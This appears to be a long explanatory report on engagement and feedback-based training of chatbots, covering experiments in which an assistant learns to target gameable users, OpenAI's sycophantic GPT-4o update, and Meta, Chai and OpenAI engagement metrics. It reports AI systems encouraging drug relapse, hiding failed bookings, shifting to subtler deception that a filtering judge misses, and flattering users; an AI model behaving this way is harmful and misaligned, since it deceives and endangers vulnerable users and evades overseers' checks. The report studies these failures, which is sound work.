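| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on every test. The tests used quiz questions and poems, which are very different from a user asking permission to relapse. Longer versions wouldn't have detected the behaviour either, unless they included the notes that set it off. The model trained only on gameable users did worse on two tests, but its feedback score stayed the same even though it was encouraging addiction and theft.

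A developer who suspects a particular trigger can test for it directly. The trained assistant advised a user against methamphetamine, but recommended it once the researchers added two lines describing the user as dependent on its guidance. Replying to a reader of the blog post, the researchers said they expected much worse scores on the standard tests if every prompt included such lines. But few testers would think to try a trigger such as a preference for red. The surest check is to read conversations like those used in training, which usually only the company has.

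Another possible check is the model's written reasoning. In the preprint, researchers asked the trained assistant to think on a hidden scratchpad before replying. A few scratchpads contained open plans to exploit a user's dependence, but far more often the reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these texts are weak evidence about intent. They do suggest that a monitor searching for explicit schemes would miss most of the harm.

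### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the assistant's good behaviour by adding safety examples from two public human preference datasets, one from Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF, to each round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harm fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy conversations. As the table shows, the added data did improve the test scores, cutting toxicity to a third of its original level, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

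The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, whatever the user's rating. They tested the filter with a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale on which anything above 2 counted as too harmful. In another variant, they turned some of the rejected replies into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining them brought little extra benefit.

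In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, yet the assistant still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly all therapy conversations. The researchers attribute this to the assistant extrapolating from the conversations that remained. Suppose the filter removes every reply with a harm score above 2. If users consistently prefer replies that score 2 to replies that score 1, training on the remaining data still rewards the more harmful replies, and the model may go on to produce replies that score 3 or 4, even though no such reply was ever rewarded. A developer would have to remove this pattern as well as the harmful replies, which is much harder.

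This failure is less serious if the judge also screens replies before users see them, since screening could block most of the overt harm in these two settings. But nearly all of the assistant's therapy replies would fail the check, so the product would be of little use.

In booking assistance, the filter changed the form of the deception. The judge had access to the failed booking and explicit instructions to treat hiding an error as deception. The assistant stopped claiming false success but began to discourage people from booking. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge did not flag this. Users may never suspect that they were talked out of a booking, whereas they will eventually discover a false one. Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole in *Targeted Manipulation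 & Deception*, a talk on the experiments. As long as ratings reward manipulation, removing one form encourages another that the detector misses.

### Are the simulated users too gullible?

The main objection is that the simulated users were easier to exploit than real people. Gameable users rewarded validation every time, and the rating model scored every reply. Real ratings are rare and erratic, as Meta's experience with hearts shows. Williams and colleagues wanted to simulate occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks directly, but the rating models were bad at it. The researchers also concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful choices to reliably make users happier.

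They reply that the argument doesn't depend on typical users behaving this way. If a model can learn to single out 2% of users, it is enough for some small group to reward harmful advice. That seems plausible, because people like validation and often rate a reply before its consequences appear. Some may even reward harmful replies on purpose. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are less gullible, but a weaker one to the objection that real feedback is less consistent, since rare, noisy ratings from a minority give training much less to learn from. Large services have far more data, but the experiments can't show whether it would be enough to compensate.

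The objection is also weaker for booking assistance, because the deception doesn't require a gullible user. A sensible person who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it succeeded. How well the deception works depends on how often the tool fails and whether users give their rating before they find out.

Some evidence comes from real people. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, training on human approval led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues think this probably understates what would happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and can't tailor its approach. That is a fair point about targeting, but users have more at stake than annotators in whether a ticket exists, and some will come back to complain.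 The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows that sycophancy can reach the public, though general flattery is not evidence that a model has singled out vulnerable people.

Direct feedback from users, like freshly collected ratings, shows more accurately what users like, but it doesn't protect against gaming when a gameable user sincerely approves of harmful advice. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that direct feedback reflects users' real preferences and so reduces the gaming that a reward model allows. In its A/B test, training on user signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model.

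Carroll concludes that anything a model knows about the person rating it can help it exploit that person's weaknesses. A developer could leave stored notes about users out of conversations used for training on ratings. That would remove the clearest signal in these experiments, but the assistant could still learn about users from what they write. It also wouldn't address weaknesses that everyone shares, such as being unable to see whether a booking went through.

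## How do companies train chatbots on engagement, and what did they find?

Few people rate a chatbot's replies, but a company can label nearly every reply for training by using behaviour such as whether the user writes back. Chai Research, whose app offers AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, described this approach in 2023. In March 2026 Meta gave a much fuller account of how it trains its AI characters. Both companies raised engagement substantially, but neither measured whether users were better off.

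### Chai's automatic labels

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, drew labels for replies from 50 million partial conversations. Under one rule, a reply was good if the user kept writing and bad if the conversation ended there. Under another, it was bad if the user pressed the button for a different reply. They also tried star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies. But 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, and training a reward model to predict four stars made no clear difference to conversation length.

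Chai used the reward model as a filter, without retraining the chatbot itself. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. Trained on 12 million labelled replies, the filter lengthened conversations by 51%. Drafting 16 replies instead of four added a further 14%, but it cost more and risked delays. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

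The most informative test ran for 30 days on groups of about 10,000 new users. Chai gave each group either the plain chatbot or a version with one of three filters, then counted how many users were still chatting on day 30.

| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
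| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that increased conversation length the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected doubled the gain in retention but barely lengthened conversations. The paper's summary links a rise of up to 70% in length to a rise of more than 30% in retention, but conversations were only 16.8% longer in the test that produced the retention figure. The paper is unfinished in places, with some results given as "X%".

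The length figures also depend on how average length is defined. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. With such extremes, an ordinary average never stabilizes as more conversations are added, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only over conversations of up to 100 messages. That reason is sound and they stated it openly, but if a better chatbot stretched a conversation from 95 messages to 200, the conversation would drop out of the average. Chai also had a commercial interest in length, since users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day.

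Chai continued to judge models by user behaviour. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that picked one of three small models at random for each reply. The system beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent. They concluded that users found it more "engaging, entertaining and useful", although the test did not measure usefulness. They concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", but they propose adding time spent, which is another engagement metric.

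### Meta's training cycle

Nie and colleagues aim to improve engagement breadth, or how regularly people use the product, and depth, or how much active users use it. They mention "total sends" in a statistical appendix, which suggests that they measure depth by counting messages.

Meta can't wait a week during training to learn whether a reply brought someone back, so it needs a score that is available immediately. Its main score comes from a preference model, a reward model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. Smaller models trained on real users' behaviour predict whether someone will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

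Meta started from Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, and built 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each cycle starts with conversations from the current version. Meta filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compare new replies, and engineers retrain the preference model. They fine-tune the chatbot on the best replies, then use reinforcement learning to raise its preference score. If the new version passes tests on stored prompts, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test with live users.

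The cycle has to be repeated because the preference model quickly goes out of date. A model trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of choices in that month's live test chats, but on only 50% to 51% in the next three batches, which is no better than chance. Retraining on each new batch raised agreement on that batch to between 63% and 67%. Newer prompts also helped. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest version gave 10.6% more depth than the same training on older ones.

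| Version | Breadth | Depth | Wins on user prompts | Wins on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

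The breadth and depth columns give the changes in the A/B tests. The "wins" columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt.

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as gains, with increases of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In their detailed figures, however, only six versions gained on both metrics, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. The changes in breadth for versions 8, 12 and 15, and in depth for versions 8 and 9, were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the improvement also came from new features. Letting users request pictures added 1.7% to breadth in version 9. In version 10 the characters began to send pictures without being asked, which Meta considers the main reason for that version's gain.

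### What went wrong with version 12

Meta released version 12 in November 2024. The reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, the highest figure for any version, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. Among live users, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

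Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Gao and colleagues had measured this kind of overoptimisation using artificial preferences. Nie's team then decided that a new version should win no more than 65% of comparisons, and ideally about 60%. They also began to treat a wide gap between results on user prompts and internal prompts as a warning.

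The evidence for the 65% ceiling is thin. According to the paper, versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded 65%, and its depth rose by 18.2%. The gap between the two kinds of prompts better distinguishes the failed version, version 12, where it was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Neither rule has been tested much, since only one version failed.

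### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding user signals directly

Meta used its models of user behaviour to help choose examples for fine-tuning, but not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. The models had learned to predict users' reactions partly from things other than the quality of the reply. People often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers higher than questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to score flattery highly. Positive reactions were more frequent in some uses than in others, so a model could predict them by recognising romantic role-play or a request for an image, whatever the quality of the reply. The models also attributed a user's existing satisfaction to the latest reply.

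Correcting the reward model doesn't always remove a chatbot's habit. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

The team behind the Meta AI assistant rewarded predicted hearts directly. Han and colleagues tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Because hearts are rare, the larger gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell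 by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

In the data used to train the heart-predicting model, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Such messages rose from 0.7% of replies to 2.8% in the version that weighted hearts more heavily, and both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link with retention, but they report no effect of the new versions on retention. A chatbot that says goodbye more often could easily earn more hearts while losing more users. The researchers also caution that retention can be much harder to predict from a reply, which helps explain why companies train on quicker signals.

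### When the prediction is right and users still don't gain

Version 12 failed because the reward model mispredicted engagement. Meta guards against this with fresh annotations, the ceiling, the comparison of two sets of prompts, and the A/B tests themselves. These safeguards can't help if the reward model predicts engagement correctly but engagement is a poor measure of benefit to users, because the new version will then pass the A/B test.

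Suppose ten people each send a character 50 messages a week. A new version leads two of them to send 100 because they now stay up late talking to it, while the other eight still send 50. Depth rises by 20%, about as much as it did with version 13. It would rise by the same amount if all ten enjoyed their chats a little more and sent 60 messages each.

Choosing replies for engagement can also make a chatbot less pleasant. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues worked with BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot. It wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get a particular reaction from the user. When the target was any response at all, controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowdworkers liked the results no better than the original replies. Pang and colleagues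 suggest that the selected replies may provoke people into writing again.

When the target was a joyful response of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5%, and crowdworkers preferred the new replies by 9.5 percentage points. The choice of signal therefore mattered a lot. But the crowdworkers most liked the version that aimed for responses of 20 words or more, which was also unfriendly 12.5% of the time, so their approval didn't rule out unfriendly replies. Pang and colleagues point out that less controversy isn't always better, since it may keep people from discussing injustice or a bad day.

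A company can also try to hold users' attention without any training, through a character's written instructions. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained the instructions for the companions in xAI's chatbot Grok for a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. One companion, Ani, was instructed to be "extremely jealous" and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Another was instructed to ask a fun question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled. Two people told the reporters that Musk had repeatedly championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. The instructions are good evidence that xAI wanted to hold users' attention, but the link to that metric rests on anonymous accounts.

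Nie and colleagues describe extensive safety checks and nothing like Ani's instructions. Automated classifiers screen characters when someone creates or changes them, and a character that fails a required rule can't go public. The system blocks unsafe prompts and replies during conversations. Before release, a new model must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. People review uncertain cases and characters that users report. Meta also monitored whether characters followed their creators' instructions, and violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

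These checks cover the characters and their replies. The report describes the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but contains no measure of users' loneliness, sleep, dependence or mood. Its table of results for all 15 versions has no row for safety violations. The engagement gains don't show whether users were happier, worse off or much the same.

### The developers' case

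Developers can reasonably argue that people return to what they enjoy. Irvine and colleagues consider entertainment the purpose of a social chatbot. On that view, enjoyment is itself a benefit, and still using the app after a month is better evidence of enjoyment than tapping a heart once. Chai's test lends this some support. Steering away from replies that users rejected brought more people back without making conversations much longer, which looks more like better quality than compulsive chatting.

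OpenAI makes a similar argument for an assistant with practical uses, saying that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them. The company also says it cares whether users did what they came to do, which a log of visits doesn't record.

The argument is harder to make in mental health, where enjoyment isn't the main purpose. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used next-day retention to choose new instructions for Ash, a support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each round, AI agents analysed past conversations and proposed up to three new sets of instructions. Clinical experts reviewed the proposals, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. It rejected any that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one that raised retention most, if any did. Over eight rounds, the measured gains compounded to 29.4%, or 13.2% after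 Zhu and colleagues corrected for the luck involved in picking winners.

They call retention an "adequate proxy" for clinical benefit and add that enough users must return before anyone can measure a longer-term effect. The app records retention automatically, whereas questionnaires are a burden and miss people who drop out. Earlier work on Ash found that people who used it more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire.

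This makes retention a sensible early check, and the clinical review and sycophancy test are protections that Chai's experiments lacked. But people who are already improving may find it easier to keep using an app, and the association may weaken once the company rewrites the chatbot's instructions to bring people back. Someone who feels well enough to stop using Ash also counts as a loss. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that symptoms change too slowly to guide each 48-hour test and that only a wider evaluation could establish lasting benefit. That evaluation is harder because Slingshot won't keep users on instructions it strongly believes are worse, so no group stayed on the original version for comparison.

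## Why did OpenAI release a flattering ChatGPT update, and what did it stand to gain?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Tests had shown that users liked the new version, and OpenAI gave those results more weight than the doubts of its experienced testers. The company published two explanations in the following days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported much of what had happened inside the company in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

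### How the update became flattering

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote in its second account that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI may already have used clicks in training to some extent, because it described them in its first account as a normal way of teaching its models.

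OpenAI did not publish the weight of each reward, but a hypothetical example shows how a small addition could have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 4 on the reward based on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary reward alone. If clicks count for more than a fifth as much as the primary reward, the flattering answer has the higher total, and training makes it more common.

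Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which is possible even if the combination was bad. If a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4, the frank answer still scores higher after any two changes, but after all three the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. This explains how engineers could miss the problem while developing the parts, but not why OpenAI released the update, because it also tested the finished model.

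### The decision to release it

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH was the most successful in A/B tests. OpenAI and its employees agree on the outline of what happened next, but the employees' details are more damaging.

| | OpenAI's accounts | Unnamed employees, in the New York Times |
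|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| Testers' doubts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | It was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user (a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone) |
| Warnings about sycophancy | Hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it | The team opened a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |

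The last row matters most because, if the team had already named the problem, OpenAI released the update despite a specific warning, not just vague unease. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was left out of the formal test results, but OpenAI's account reflects better on its managers.

OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its published rules discouraged the behaviour. Such a test could have settled the argument, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without one, managers had to weigh favourable metrics against testers' impressions. OpenAI says it chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

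OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

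The public mocked a version that test users had liked. One explanation is that compliments become tiresome with repetition and lose their value when people compare screenshots and find that ChatGPT gives everyone the same praise. But the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and they may not have been typical. The company has not published the A/B results, so most users may still have liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it. If so, OpenAI chose to roll back the update despite its score.

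OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some versions first on volunteers. These changes are sensible, but the company still makes the final decision, and testers did not gain a veto.

### Was it manipulation?

The evidence suggests that OpenAI made an error under commercial pressure. The company admitted that it relied on a misleading score. Proving that it intended to mislead would require evidence that managers knew flattery was raising the score and released the update for that reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the harm to some users as inadvertent, although many of their sources had little reason to protect the company. OpenAI also reversed its decision within four days and published details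 that embarrassed it.

OpenAI could still have avoided the error. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received many strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress.

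OpenAI chose HH's replacement more deliberately. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told users that it had "more balanced behavior". That was true compared with HH, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore knowingly accepted some sycophancy to keep abilities that it could measure.

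The distinction also matters for judging harm. HH was fully available for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which lasted for weeks or months. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH wasn't available long enough to account for most of these cases. GG and other versions of GPT‑4o are more plausible contributors, though a list of cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

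### What the company stood to gain

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, with help from an audience measurement company that it later bought. Some colleagues, who were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, objected. Turley recalled them asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

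OpenAI needed billions of dollars for chips, data centres and staff. A free user who returns often is more likely to buy a subscription, and growth helps to attract investors. By November 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Advertising can't have been the immediate reason for the update, because ChatGPT carried no ads until February 2026.

GPT‑4o seems to have helped OpenAI gain users. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, cites people involved in training the model. They said that OpenAI had trained its updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, and that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. These sources are anonymous, and new ChatGPT features could also have attracted people in those years, but their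 account suggests that managers associated GPT‑4o's personality with growth.

That association made the problem harder to fix. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑5, which validated users less and challenged delusions more readily, but some people found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and complained that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant adding at least ten million.

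The memo shows that daily use was again an urgent target for OpenAI six months after a version with high return rates had embarrassed the company, so the pressure behind that mistake had not gone away. But nobody has reported that the memo included a request for more flattery, and OpenAI could have met the target with faster or more accurate answers. OpenAI had also committed in the meantime to letting other concerns block a release, so the memo doesn't show that it had abandoned the lesson of the first mistake.

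Altman declared a "code red" in December, after Google released a strong new model. Staff were to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. The memo called for "better use of user signals" and for first place on public rankings like LM Arena, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Tangermann infers from the memo's emphasis on feedback that OpenAI was willing to risk more sycophancy. That emphasis is weak evidence, and so is the "code red" label, since OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses it whenever it wants staff to concentrate on one thing.

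### When only one task has a number

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that helps explain how capable, well-meaning people can end up in this position. In the model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. One of their examples was paying teachers by test results, which may lead teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity.

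Suppose a team has ten days to improve an assistant. It can spend them on appeal, which raises the return rate, or on candour, which nobody measures. Let *a* be the days spent on appeal, so that 10 − *a* remain for candour. Users need both, because they won't read a tedious answer and can't rely on a dishonest one, so let their benefit be the product

$$U = a(10 - a)$$

The team cares about this benefit, but it also receives a bonus of *b* points for each day spent on appeal. It therefore chooses *a* to maximise

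$$a(10 - a) + ba$$

The best choice is *a* = 5 + *b*/2, as long as the bonus is no higher than 10.

| Bonus per day of appeal work | Days on appeal | Days on candour | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

From the top row to the bottom, the measured result improves by 80% while the benefit falls by 64%. The team cares equally about users in every row and never falsifies anything. An employer who sees only the second column would think the bonus was working well.

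Hill and Valentino-DeVries report goals and launch decisions, but they don't report that pay was linked to user return rates. Even without extra pay, approval to release a version can be a powerful reward for the people who built it.

One remedy that follows from the model is to weaken the reward for the measured task. The team in the example does the most good with no bonus at all. Another remedy is to measure candour as well, as OpenAI promised to do with its sycophancy tests. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. OpenAI had a similar arrangement in April 2025, when a separate team judged ChatGPT's tone, but it failed because that team could only advise.

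Measured and unmeasured tasks don't always compete. If users can quickly spot a mistake, accuracy brings them back, so rewarding return rates also encourages accuracy. This is probably true of much coding work, but it is less true of praise for a business plan, because the plan may take a year to fail.

### The retirement of GPT‑4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT‑4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT‑5. Users protested, and within days Altman restored the older model for paying customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT‑4o before deciding when to remove it.

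On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth and control over personality. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that safety was also a reason. They said company officials had described GPT‑4o's potential for harm in internal meetings as difficult to contain and had wanted to move people to safer models.

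The 0.1% figure was a poor measure of demand. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT‑4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat, but the percentage was apparently a share of all ChatGPT users. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates the number at about 100,000 people, and To Vima suggests hundreds of thousands. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers that month, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). If 500,000 people still used the model, they were 1% of subscribers, which is small but ten times the published share.

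More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement of GPT‑4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt and encouraging him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had made her more confident. These accounts deserve weight because users can often tell whether a conversation helped them, but people the model harmed are less likely to sign a petition to keep it.

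The evidence of harm is also biased. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involve GPT‑4o. But GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so it would probably dominate such a list even if it were no more dangerous than competing models. In October 2025, Altman said that some users "really love" the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want.

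OpenAI retired GPT‑4o against the wishes of some of its most devoted customers, which suggests that it won't keep everything people return to. This is limited evidence, though, because the company waited until few people used the model and had already built some of its warmth into the replacements.

### Advertising and subscriptions in 2026

ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, so roughly one user in twelve pays. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also shown ads to people on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States. The more expensive plans have no ads.

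In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers, that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The last promise doesn't cover daily return rates, so a goal like the one in the Code Orange memo would be compatible with it.

OpenAI's ad revenue is still small but has grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* puts that at about 2.5% of the company's total revenue. In December the finance chief, Sarah Friar, mentioned a rate of $3 billion, but acknowledged that this was annualized from Cyber Monday sales alone. The rate had reached $2 billion less than a month earlier.

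*ChatGPT-Werbung erreicht Jahrestempo von 3 Milliarden Dollar* (2026) cites forecasts OpenAI gave investors of $100 billion in advertising revenue in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 a year per user. Ads now earn less than $2 per user, at an annual rate of $2 billion from 1.2 billion users. To meet the forecasts, OpenAI would need slightly more than twice as many users and more than twenty times as much advertising revenue from each. Better-targeted or more expensive ads could provide some of that increase, but the simplest way to show users more ads is to get them to ask more questions.

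One research firm expects less than half of the planned sum, according to the same article. OpenAI also has a reason to look for new income now. Its total revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months before and below its internal projections, according to Gupta's *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users can trust a model's answers if its developer trains it to generate advertising revenue. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, and its principles forbid it. The more immediate risk is that a company could keep ads entirely separate from answers and still prefer the version of its assistant that brings people back more often, because each visit is another chance to show an ad.

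### Reasons to hold back

Subscribers pay a fixed price, but each reply uses computing power, so heavy use costs the company money. If a reply costs 1 cent, someone on a $20 plan who sends 500 messages a month costs $5 to serve. Someone who sends 3,000 costs $30, and the company loses $10. A subscription business therefore wants people to find the product useful enough to renew, but not to use it so much that they cost more than they pay.

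Ads and usage limits weaken this restraint. About 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad in August, according to web traffic data cited by Asianet Newsable. If each reply costs 1 cent, each ad would have to earn nearly 4 cents to cover all the replies, and if ads earned more than that, extra messages from free users would be profitable. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Heavy use can also lead to sales when subscribers reach their limits. After OpenAI corrected a billing error in November, subscribers began to reach their limits on its newest models sooner, which Gupta notes could lead heavy users to buy credits or a more expensive plan.

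Lawsuits give OpenAI a more direct reason to avoid sycophancy. It faced five wrongful-death suits in November 2025, and by February 2026 a California judge had decided to combine 13 cases involving suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing. More followed in the autumn. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, which alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports on another, over a woman who died after GPT‑4o allegedly advised her to stop taking epilepsy medicine, and adds that eight states have brought their own cases.

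OpenAI disputes some of these allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in April 2025, the company denied responsibility and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. But even a company that expects to win has a reason to avoid more such cases. The lawsuits may reveal internal documents about the April decision, which would be better evidence of intent than anything now public.

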